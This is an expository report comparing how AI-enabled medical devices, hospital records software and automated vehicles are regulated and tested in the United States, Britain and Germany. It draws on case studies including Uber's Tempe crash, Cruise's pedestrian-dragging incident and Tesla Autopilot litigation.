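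*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that makers had reported a clinical performance study for about half of the devices when the FDA authorised them, and for a quarter they stated that they had done none. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2 per cent involved randomised trials. Evidence that patients end up healthier is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found that only three of the cleared devices had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

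It is less clear that the missing studies lead to unsafe products. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43 by August 2024:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

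The threefold difference shrinks when the calculation includes other characteristics. Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7 per cent chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap almost completely. The type of product seems to matter more. Companies recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of standalone programs.

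Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that doesn't check its product won't find the faults that would lead to a recall. The most commonly reported problem among the recalled devices was how people used them, which a test on stored images would probably miss.

These figures fit the prediction that firms investigate harm when permission depends on the findings. Here permission mostly depends on whether a product resembles an older one, and makers supply little clinical evidence. Studies of devices that the FDA moved between approval routes test the effect of the rules more directly.

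### Hospital records

Hospital records software spread without even this much review. It stores patients' histories and test results, and doctors increasingly use it to order drugs. The share of American hospitals with a basic electronic records system rose from about 9 per cent in 2008 to 84 per cent in 2015, according to the federal office for health IT. A 2009 law offered hospitals and doctors billions of dollars to adopt certified systems. Certification mainly tested whether a system had certain functions, and did not require a safety case.

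The FDA thought it had jurisdiction over this software. In February 2010 Jeffrey Shuren, a senior FDA official, told a federal advisory group that the software was legally a medical device but that the agency had largely chosen not to enforce the requirements. Over two years it had nevertheless received 260 reports of malfunctions that could have harmed patients, including 44 injuries and 6 deaths. Most of the reports were voluntary, so nobody knew how many incidents went unreported.

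Vendors meanwhile used contracts to decide who would pay. Koppel and Kreda (2009), in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*, described terms that made the hospital liable even when the vendor's software was at fault and the vendor knew about it. Vendors argued that doctors, as trained professionals, should notice an error before it reaches a patient.

Such a contract does not stop a patient from suing the vendor, but the hospital may have to pay. In principle this need not make the software worse, because a hospital that expects to pay for accidents can demand a safer product or a lower price. But it can do that only if it knows about the faults, and some contracts also restricted what customers could share with each other, including screenshots.

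The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, examined the problem in *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012). Its committee found mixed evidence on whether the technology made care safer, and could not say how much harm the technology did. It blamed this gap partly on the contracts and the lack of systematic reporting. It wanted vendors to register their products, run quality programmes and report deaths and serious injuries. It also proposed an independent federal body to investigate accidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft.

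The majority feared that immediately regulating records systems as devices would hold back innovation, so it recommended that the FDA instead prepare to step in if other measures failed. One member, the physician Richard Cook, dissented and argued that the software belonged in the highest class of medical device. Congress never created the investigating body.

### Do the systems catch dangerous prescriptions?

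The best long-run evidence comes from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that large employers founded to improve hospital care. A hospital loads fictional patients into its own records system. A doctor then enters orders for them, many based on prescriptions that have harmed real people, and records which orders trigger a warning. One order might prescribe penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, and another a normal dose of a drug for a patient whose kidneys can't clear it. The test also includes orders that should not trigger a warning, because doctors soon learn to ignore a system that warns them about everything.

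Metzger and colleagues (2010), in *Mixed Results in the Safety Performance of Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reported results from 62 hospitals. Their systems missed almost half of the orders that could have killed the patient. Classen and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018*, then followed more than 2,000 hospitals:

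| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 54% | 66% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies | 70% | 86% |
| Advanced checks, such as kidney function | 30% | 46% |

After nearly a decade and a large public investment, the average system tested still missed about a third of the problems. Hospitals take the test voluntarily, and those that repeat it can adjust their settings to improve their scores, so the average hospital nationwide may miss more.

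Scores on basic and advanced checks each rose by about 16 points. The federal payment programme required systems to check for allergies and for drugs that interact badly, which both count as basic checks. If that requirement were the main reason for the improvement, the basic scores, which were already higher, should have risen more than the advanced ones.

The scores also depend on which warnings each hospital chooses to turn on, so two hospitals with the same vendor's product can get very different results. A rule that covered only the vendor would miss this part of the engineering.

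### An exemption, and the FDA's position in 2026

In December 2016, after most hospitals had bought this software, Congress settled jurisdiction over much of it by removing it from the FDA's authority. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act excluded certain medical software from the definition of a device. Software for ordinary patient records is excluded if it meets certain conditions and does not interpret the data to diagnose or treat anyone. The Act also addressed the secrecy problem by barring vendors of certified systems from restricting what customers say about safety.

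The exclusion also covers some software that gives advice. Such software must meet all four conditions described in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with the usual kinds of medical information, such as patient data and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

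The last condition affects design directly, because a company that wants to stay outside device regulation has to show doctors the reasoning behind its software's recommendations. This is easy for a program that applies a published guideline and hard for a large neural network. Showing the reasoning may well improve the product, but a doctor with two minutes per patient might still accept whatever the software recommends.

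In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that interpreted the conditions strictly. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the agency had added limits not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. Software that gives a doctor one recommendation can now avoid review if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that more products will reach the market without premarket review. On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports.

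The exclusion for advice covers only software for professionals. Programs that give medical recommendations to patients or their carers generally remain devices, according to CITI Program, a training provider. A chatbot sold to diagnose rashes would therefore fall under FDA regulation. But the legal definition depends on the maker's intended use, and a general-purpose chatbot can answer the same questions about a rash without being sold as a medical product. The FDA has said it plans to identify devices that use language models in a later version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, and has encouraged makers to disclose them.

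### Law or function?

Some of the difference between the Therac-25's successors and records software comes from what they do. A radiotherapy machine acts on the patient's body within a second, while a records system usually acts through a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, any of whom may catch a mistake. Records systems also have thousands of functions, and every hospital sets them up differently, which makes them much harder to test before sale.

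Yet a tenfold drug overdose can kill, just as a radiation overdose can. The software that controls an infusion pump needs a risk file and a safety class, while the software a doctor uses to order the same drug may need neither. In 2010 the FDA believed that both were devices. The agency and then Congress decided which software to regulate, and function alone does not explain their decisions.

Programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, allow a closer comparison because companies have sold them both with and without FDA clearance. Epic, the largest American medical records vendor, included one in its system without clearance, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's program on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The program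 missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

One way to score such a program is by the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

Another company, Prenosis, submitted its sepsis program to the FDA, which authorised it in April 2024. Prenosis had tested the program on patients from hospitals that had not supplied its training data, and it scored 0.81. We would expect this pattern if an approval rule makes firms check their products before launch, when they could otherwise leave the checking to others.

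The two scores are not directly comparable. Prenosis used extra blood tests, studied patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection, and had no existing network of hospitals in which to install an untested product. A start-up might also have sought authorisation mainly to win customers' trust. The FDA's review does seem to have changed when the outside test took place, but it did not require a trial showing that fewer patients died.

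## Automated driving in the United States: deployment under divided authority

An American company can put a self-driving car on the road without showing any federal official how well it drives. NHTSA is responsible for vehicles and the states are responsible for drivers. This division predates automated driving, and neither responsibility clearly covers the software that replaces the driver.

Driver assistance leaves a person responsible for watching the road, while an automated driving system does all the driving, at least in certain places and weather. More capable driver assistance began to reach ordinary customers in October 2015, when Tesla switched on Autopilot in their cars. August 2023 is a reasonable date for the large-scale deployment of driverless taxis, because California then let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. On both dates, no federal standard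 covered the driving itself.

### Who controls the car and who controls the driver

Carmakers certify their own compliance with NHTSA's standards, but the agency can act even where it has no standard. If it suspects a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a longer engineering analysis and then a recall. Carmakers usually start the recall before the agency orders one. The remedy for a software defect is often an update that the car downloads.

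NHTSA therefore has considerable power over driving software after a company deploys it, but very little before. This was partly deliberate. Carp (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes a 2013 statement in which the agency warned that premature regulation could hold back safer technology. NHTSA published guidance instead. The 2017 version listed 12 topics, such as how a car detects objects, and invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment. By late 2019 only 16 had done so, while 62 had received permits to test in California alone, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NHTSA published no evaluation of the submissions.

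A company does need federal permission to leave out the controls that a human driver would use. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards so that it could charge for rides in cars with no manual controls. NHTSA had not decided by late June 2026, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Zoox would not have needed the exemption if it had put the same software in an ordinary car. In June NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive, though those cars would still have to stop within the same distance. The agency noted that whether a car brakes when it should is a separate question.

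The states have answered that question differently. California requires separate permits for testing with a person in the car, testing with nobody in it, and offering the cars to the public. A second state agency decides who may charge fares. In 2019 Pennsylvania had a voluntary process, which all six developers testing there had completed. Arizona required nothing beyond ordinary traffic law if somebody sat in the car. If nobody did, the company had to send a written statement that the car met a few basic conditions, and the state had no process for checking the statement.

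Liability suits rest mainly on state law, though federal courts hear some of them. NHTSA has no standard for driving software, so a company has little basis for arguing that federal law preempts a claim about how the software drove.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a state permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

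The car, a modified Volvo, had a test operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next from the car's records:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, changing repeatedly | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane | None |
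| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The car hit her at 39 mph.

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore registered a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which appeared stationary. It also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

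Uber's engineers built in the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to react, but the operator got no warning when it began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision when the pause ended, the design did not allow hard braking just to make the impact less severe. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph if it had braked as soon as it registered the emergency, with the quicker build-up of braking that Uber later allowed.

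Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar interfered with each other. That left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. It recorded its operators on camera but seldom checked the footage. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no dedicated safety manager.

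Uber stopped all road tests the next day, before anyone ordered it to. When it resumed in December 2018, in Pittsburgh, it had made these changes:

| Before the crash | After |
|---|---|
| Tracking history lost when an object's classification changed | History kept |
| No crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Crossing treated as possible |
| One-second pause, and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No pause, and hard braking even to reduce the harm |
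| Volvo's automatic braking off | On, after engineers changed the radar frequency |
| One operator, at up to 45 mph | Two operators, at up to 25 mph, with live monitoring of attention |
| No safety department | Independent department led by a safety specialist |

Uber reran the crash in simulation with the new software. The car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber ran this test itself on a crash it already knew about, passing was a minimum requirement for the new software.

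These changes are hard to credit to any one authority. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the company had already stopped. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and its final report came almost a year after Uber returned to public roads, though its investigators had told Uber about problems as they found them. Pennsylvania wrote its testing guidance in July 2018 with the crash in mind, and Uber obtained a permit under it before resuming. But Uber used two operators, even though the guidance allowed one at 25 mph or less.

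Most of the fixes needed no scientific advance. A reviewer could have found the braking rule before the crash by asking what the car would do when it could not avoid hitting someone, but Arizona had no such reviewer. California might have missed the rule too, because its permit conditions for testing with an operator centred on training, supervision and earlier tests in controlled conditions.

American law had also not settled in advance who would be responsible for the driving, whereas some foreign statutes now name a responsible company. Uber settled with members of the woman's family within weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a paper on the history of autopilot and cruise control, had found that in earlier cases, too, responsibility stayed with people even as machines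 took over more of the work.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had every permit California required. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

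Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to another classification error. The software classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after one. That response is usually sensible, and regulators call it reaching a "minimal risk condition". Arizona required companies to state that their driverless cars could do this, and a company could have signed that statement about this car in good faith.

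California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by not disclosing the dragging at first. Cruise's outside lawyers later found that its staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging.

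Two weeks after the suspension, Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated them to stay where they were after a collision like this one. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had then driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver, so Cruise could not have counted on finding the fault by driving more. It might have done better to ask what a car should do when a person is underneath it.

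The recall went through NHTSA, but the suspension probably put more pressure on Cruise because it took the company's cars off the streets of its main city. The later penalties were small for a company of General Motors' size. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition.

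California could suspend permits, but it took 22 days after the crash to do so. Arizona had no permit system, yet its governor had suspended Uber's testing in eight days. A permit is most useful before a crash, if the application makes engineers examine the right hazard, but California's application did not reveal the hazard in this case.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The driver must supervise, and for years the car checked this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to make such systems work only on the kinds of road they were designed for, but Tesla largely left drivers to decide where to use Autopilot.

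NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not stop drivers from misusing the system. The recall's software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automated steering, and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

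Of the three companies' changes, Tesla's is the easiest to trace to an authority, because Tesla made it while disagreeing with NHTSA's analysis. It is less clear whether the change worked. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part. The agency immediately opened another investigation into the remedy, because crashes had continued and drivers could switch off part of the update.

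The first big jury verdict came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he bent down to find his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The jury accepted the argument that the car was defective even though the driver was plainly at fault. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the award (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

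Tesla appealed. In July 2026 business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, objecting that it would impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla, asking the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages if it did not reverse the verdict (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That would reduce the total to about $170 million.

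The business groups' complaint about uncertainty is reasonable, whether or not the verdict was right. Tesla sold the car in 2019, and seven years later its engineers still could not be sure whether Florida law had required a better check on the driver. Kolstad and colleagues modelled this problem, but their account supports a clear minimum standard, while the groups were asking the court for less liability.

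Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury. One concerned a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the car's driver. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms of the settlement are confidential. In a suit by customers over Tesla's self-driving claims, a federal appeals court broke up the class action, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports.

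So far the suits have had a more visible effect on Tesla's legal strategy than on its cars. Tesla began monitoring drivers with a camera in 2021, and the recall came in 2023, both before the verdict. Even the California DMV, which could suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars, mainly changed how Tesla marketed them. The DMV dropped its threat of suspension in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" to sell cars in the state.

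### What the crash reports can show

Before June 2021, NHTSA often learned of crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems from the news or from complaints. That month it issued a standing order requiring developers and carmakers to report them, the most serious within one day. The 2025 amendment extended that deadline to five days and exempted robotaxi crashes that caused no injury and less than about $1,000 of damage. Carmakers also no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash only because a vehicle needed towing. Covington calls the changes modest.

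The order has led to an investigation and a penalty. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride, which tests automated cars in Texas, after reading its crash reports and watching footage. The cars seemed to have trouble changing lanes and responding to other vehicles or to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane ahead. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was for breaking the order.

But the crash reports cannot show which company is safest. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data after a crash will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so Tesla's large count partly reflects its better data.

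### What developers built without a mandate

The industry has written its own standards, but no federal rule requires companies to follow them. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. The ratings combine into a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous work. Removing the driver usually raises the level, because nobody is left to take control.

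The automated system in the Tempe car reported no sensor or system failures. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, where every part works as built but the design cannot cope with the situation, such as a person pushing a bicycle in the dark. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking for a phone.

UL 4600, published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The developer must address each hazard on a long list or justify leaving it out. Once the cars are in service, the developer must check that its assumptions still hold. An assessor independent of the project reviews the case. The standard does not set an acceptable crash rate. The NTSB noted, when the standard was still a draft, that it would give little guidance on road testing, which is what Uber was doing.

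In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that would have given outside assessment a federal role. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

In 2023 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its safety case, which covers the car's hardware, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. Each software release has to meet acceptance criteria set by the company. In one kind of test, engineers reconstruct real crashes, replace a driver with Waymo's software, and compare the result with that of a model driver who is sober and never looks away. When each was put in the role of the responding car in a set of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. The model driver is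 a much tougher comparison than the average driver, but Waymo chose both the model and the crashes.

Its road record is stronger evidence. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 85% |
| Any injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 96% |
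| Any injury, with a pedestrian | 92% |
| Any injury, with a cyclist | 82% |

The first figure is based on only a few crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent. The figures for human drivers need adjusting because people do not report every minor crash to the police and Waymo's cars drive more in busy areas. The comparison also left out freeways.

The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Americans suffer about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would result in only about 0.7 deaths. A company would need about 230 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is below that average. Waymo has since published data on more than twice as many miles as this study covered.

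A separate study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 2 injury claims and 9 property damage claims, while human drivers would have produced about 26 and 78. Waymo took part in this study too, but two kinds of data with different weaknesses both favor its cars, and the difference is too large for reporting quirks to explain easily.

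But a good average can hide a repeated mistake. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reports. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. In April one drove into flood water in Texas, and the company recalled about 3,500 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A fault in shared software can make a whole fleet repeat a mistake that would otherwise be limited to one human driver, though the company can also correct the whole fleet at once.

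### Rules still unsettled in 2026

Congress has never passed a law devoted to the safety of automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would create federal safety standards, preempt state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) explains.

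Preemption is the main obstacle. In February a House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed to what they saw as premature limits on state authority, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Debbie Dingell, one of the opponents, had co-sponsored the bill before withdrawing. If federal law displaced California's permits before NHTSA had finished its own standard, there could be a period when neither was in force.

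Trucks have proved less divisive. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for automated trucks. Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite that title, only the committee had passed the bill at the time. Any bill that Congress does not enact by early January 2027 will lapse.

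NHTSA is working on driving standards under its existing powers. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said in a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal that it wants to define the "behavioral competencies" a car needs, with tests that let a manufacturer know for certain whether it complies. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That date is more than five years after driverless taxis began charging for rides throughout San Francisco.

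States and cities have kept filling the gap. California still requires its three permits. Since July 2026, its police, who have no driver to ticket when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, have been able to send the company a notice instead. San Francisco does not control the permits, and it has complained to the federal government about Waymo's traffic jams and failures during power cuts (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Texas has a new law of its own. In November, a member of Washington, D.C.'s council proposed limiting each operator to 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*).

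### Same law, different engineering

Companies working under the same unsettled law did not make similar mistakes, which suggests that unsettled law does not by itself produce bad engineering. Waymo was testing a few miles from Uber under the same Arizona orders. Waymo published a safety report in October 2017, while Uber published its first in November 2018, eight months after the crash. In San Francisco, Waymo and Cruise also worked under the same permits.

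Companies' driver assistance systems differ in the same way. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, and allowed it only on highways the company had mapped. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on many other roads and did not use a camera to monitor them until 2021. No federal rule required General Motors to be stricter than Tesla.

Business plans may help explain these differences. Money does not, since all four parent companies could have paid for a serious accident. Waymo began as a Google research project in 2009 and could wait, whereas Uber had started late and feared that a rival's robotaxis would destroy its main business. General Motors could lose customers if a new feature frightened them, but Tesla faced the same risk.

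The spread does not show that the law was harmless. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, rated the safeguards on 14 driver assistance systems. It judged one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Better safeguards were evidently possible, but most makers had not built them. Covington reports that in 2026, after investigating two more fatal crashes, the NTSB was still asking NHTSA to write safety rules for these systems.

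A minimum standard would have required little of Waymo beyond what it was already doing. It could have changed much at Uber, where the missing safeguards included a second operator and the automatic brakes that Volvo had installed. Cruise is a harder case for those who favour requiring permission before deployment, because the fault remained even though the state had reviewed the company's application.

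## Automated driving in Britain, Germany and the UN rules: law written first

Britain and Germany wrote their main laws on automated driving before any company there carried the public in driverless cars. Nobody in Europe had launched a fully driverless passenger service by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Several American and Chinese cities already had such services.

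Europe's automated driving technology is much the same as that of the United States, which makes this the closest comparison. It can show how an early law affects designs and paperwork, but there has been too little driverless driving in Europe to reveal an effect on safety. European lawmakers could also learn from earlier American accidents. Britain's law reform bodies finished the review behind its main statute in January 2022, nearly four years after Uber's crash in Tempe.

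### What a British company must show

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport minister may authorise a car for automated use only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it so that they can step in immediately. A Tesla on Autopilot would not qualify, because its driver has to supervise. The minister judges the car for particular places and conditions, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for towns.

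The minister must judge safety using a statement of principles that Parliament has approved. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The first aim is stricter. Suppose the average driver injures someone once in a million miles, and a careful and competent driver does so once in two million. A car that injures someone once in 1.5 million miles would make the roads safer by replacing average drivers, but would still be less safe than a careful and competent one.

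Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. The company needs a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the car up to the standard after sale. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the minister can fine the company, order it to prevent a repeat, or withdraw the authorisation. The minister can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion while investigating.

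For journeys where nobody in the car can take over, ministers can require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. If a taxi stops on a level crossing, the operator has to notice and get it moved, and the self-driving entity has to correct the software that stopped it there.

A person who sits in the car and could take control is a "user-in-charge", and cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, or deliberate tampering to make the system work where it shouldn't.

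Because of this immunity, engineers must make the request noticeable to anyone who could legally sit in the seat, including people with disabilities. The car must keep driving safely while it waits for a response, and remain safe if the person never responds. A British company could not rely, as Uber did, on an attentive person in the seat as its main safeguard.

In June 2026, the authorisation scheme, the company's duties and the user's immunity had still not come into force, and the government planned to complete implementation in the second half of 2027. Only the permit scheme for passenger services had started, on 15 May 2026. Britain has decided who will be responsible for the driving before finishing the standard for how well the car must drive.

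### Disclosure and investigation

Cruise paid modest penalties in the United States for leaving the dragged pedestrian out of its crash reports. The British Act makes similar conduct a crime that can carry a prison sentence. A company commits an offence if it gives the minister misleading safety information or withholds safety information that the rules require. The duty begins when the company applies, before it has any authorised cars on the road.

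A senior manager who consents to or connives in the offence can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years for someone who destroys evidence of a danger that then kills or seriously injures somebody. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to avoid giving false information or withholding information.

These penalties should discourage concealment, but a company that never looks for a hazard has nothing to conceal, which is the problem Figueroa and colleagues modelled. The Act counters the incentive not to look by requiring ministers to assess each car before authorising it, and by letting them require companies to collect data. How well this works will depend on which data ministers require.

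The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to find the cause, without assigning blame. They can demand documents, interview people and search premises, usually with a warrant. Their reports can include facts that suggest who was at fault, but cannot give an opinion on it. Engineers will presumably speak more freely to an inspector than to a prosecutor. That could change if courts can use the reports as evidence, a question the Act leaves to ministers.

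### Insurers pay first

Britain settled who pays for accidents caused by automated cars before deciding who may deploy them. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer must compensate people hurt when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driver's seat can also claim, unless the accident was wholly their fault for letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

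The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. It can also refuse to pay policyholders for their own injuries if they altered the software against the policy's terms, or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. This gives owners a reason to accept updates and makes the manufacturer's update system part of the car's safety design.

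The insurance rule has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to cars the government has officially recognised as able to drive themselves. The government had recognised none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act, so the rule covered no cars for at least its first three years.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention from the road while an approved system drives. They must remain alert enough to take over when the system signals them to, or when the need is obvious. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system, so that investigators can tell which was driving.

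Germany hardly needed a new rule on who pays for accidents, because a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, was already liable without proof of fault and had to carry insurance. The 2017 law doubled the ceiling on this liability for automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. Victims can claim more if they prove fault.

A second German law, in 2021, allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. The manufacturer needs a permit from the federal motor authority, and the keeper needs a state authority's approval for the area. The keeper must also provide a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

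If a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line, the vehicle must stop safely, propose driving around the van, and send the supervisor enough information to judge the proposal. The supervisor does not have to watch every journey or steer the vehicle remotely.

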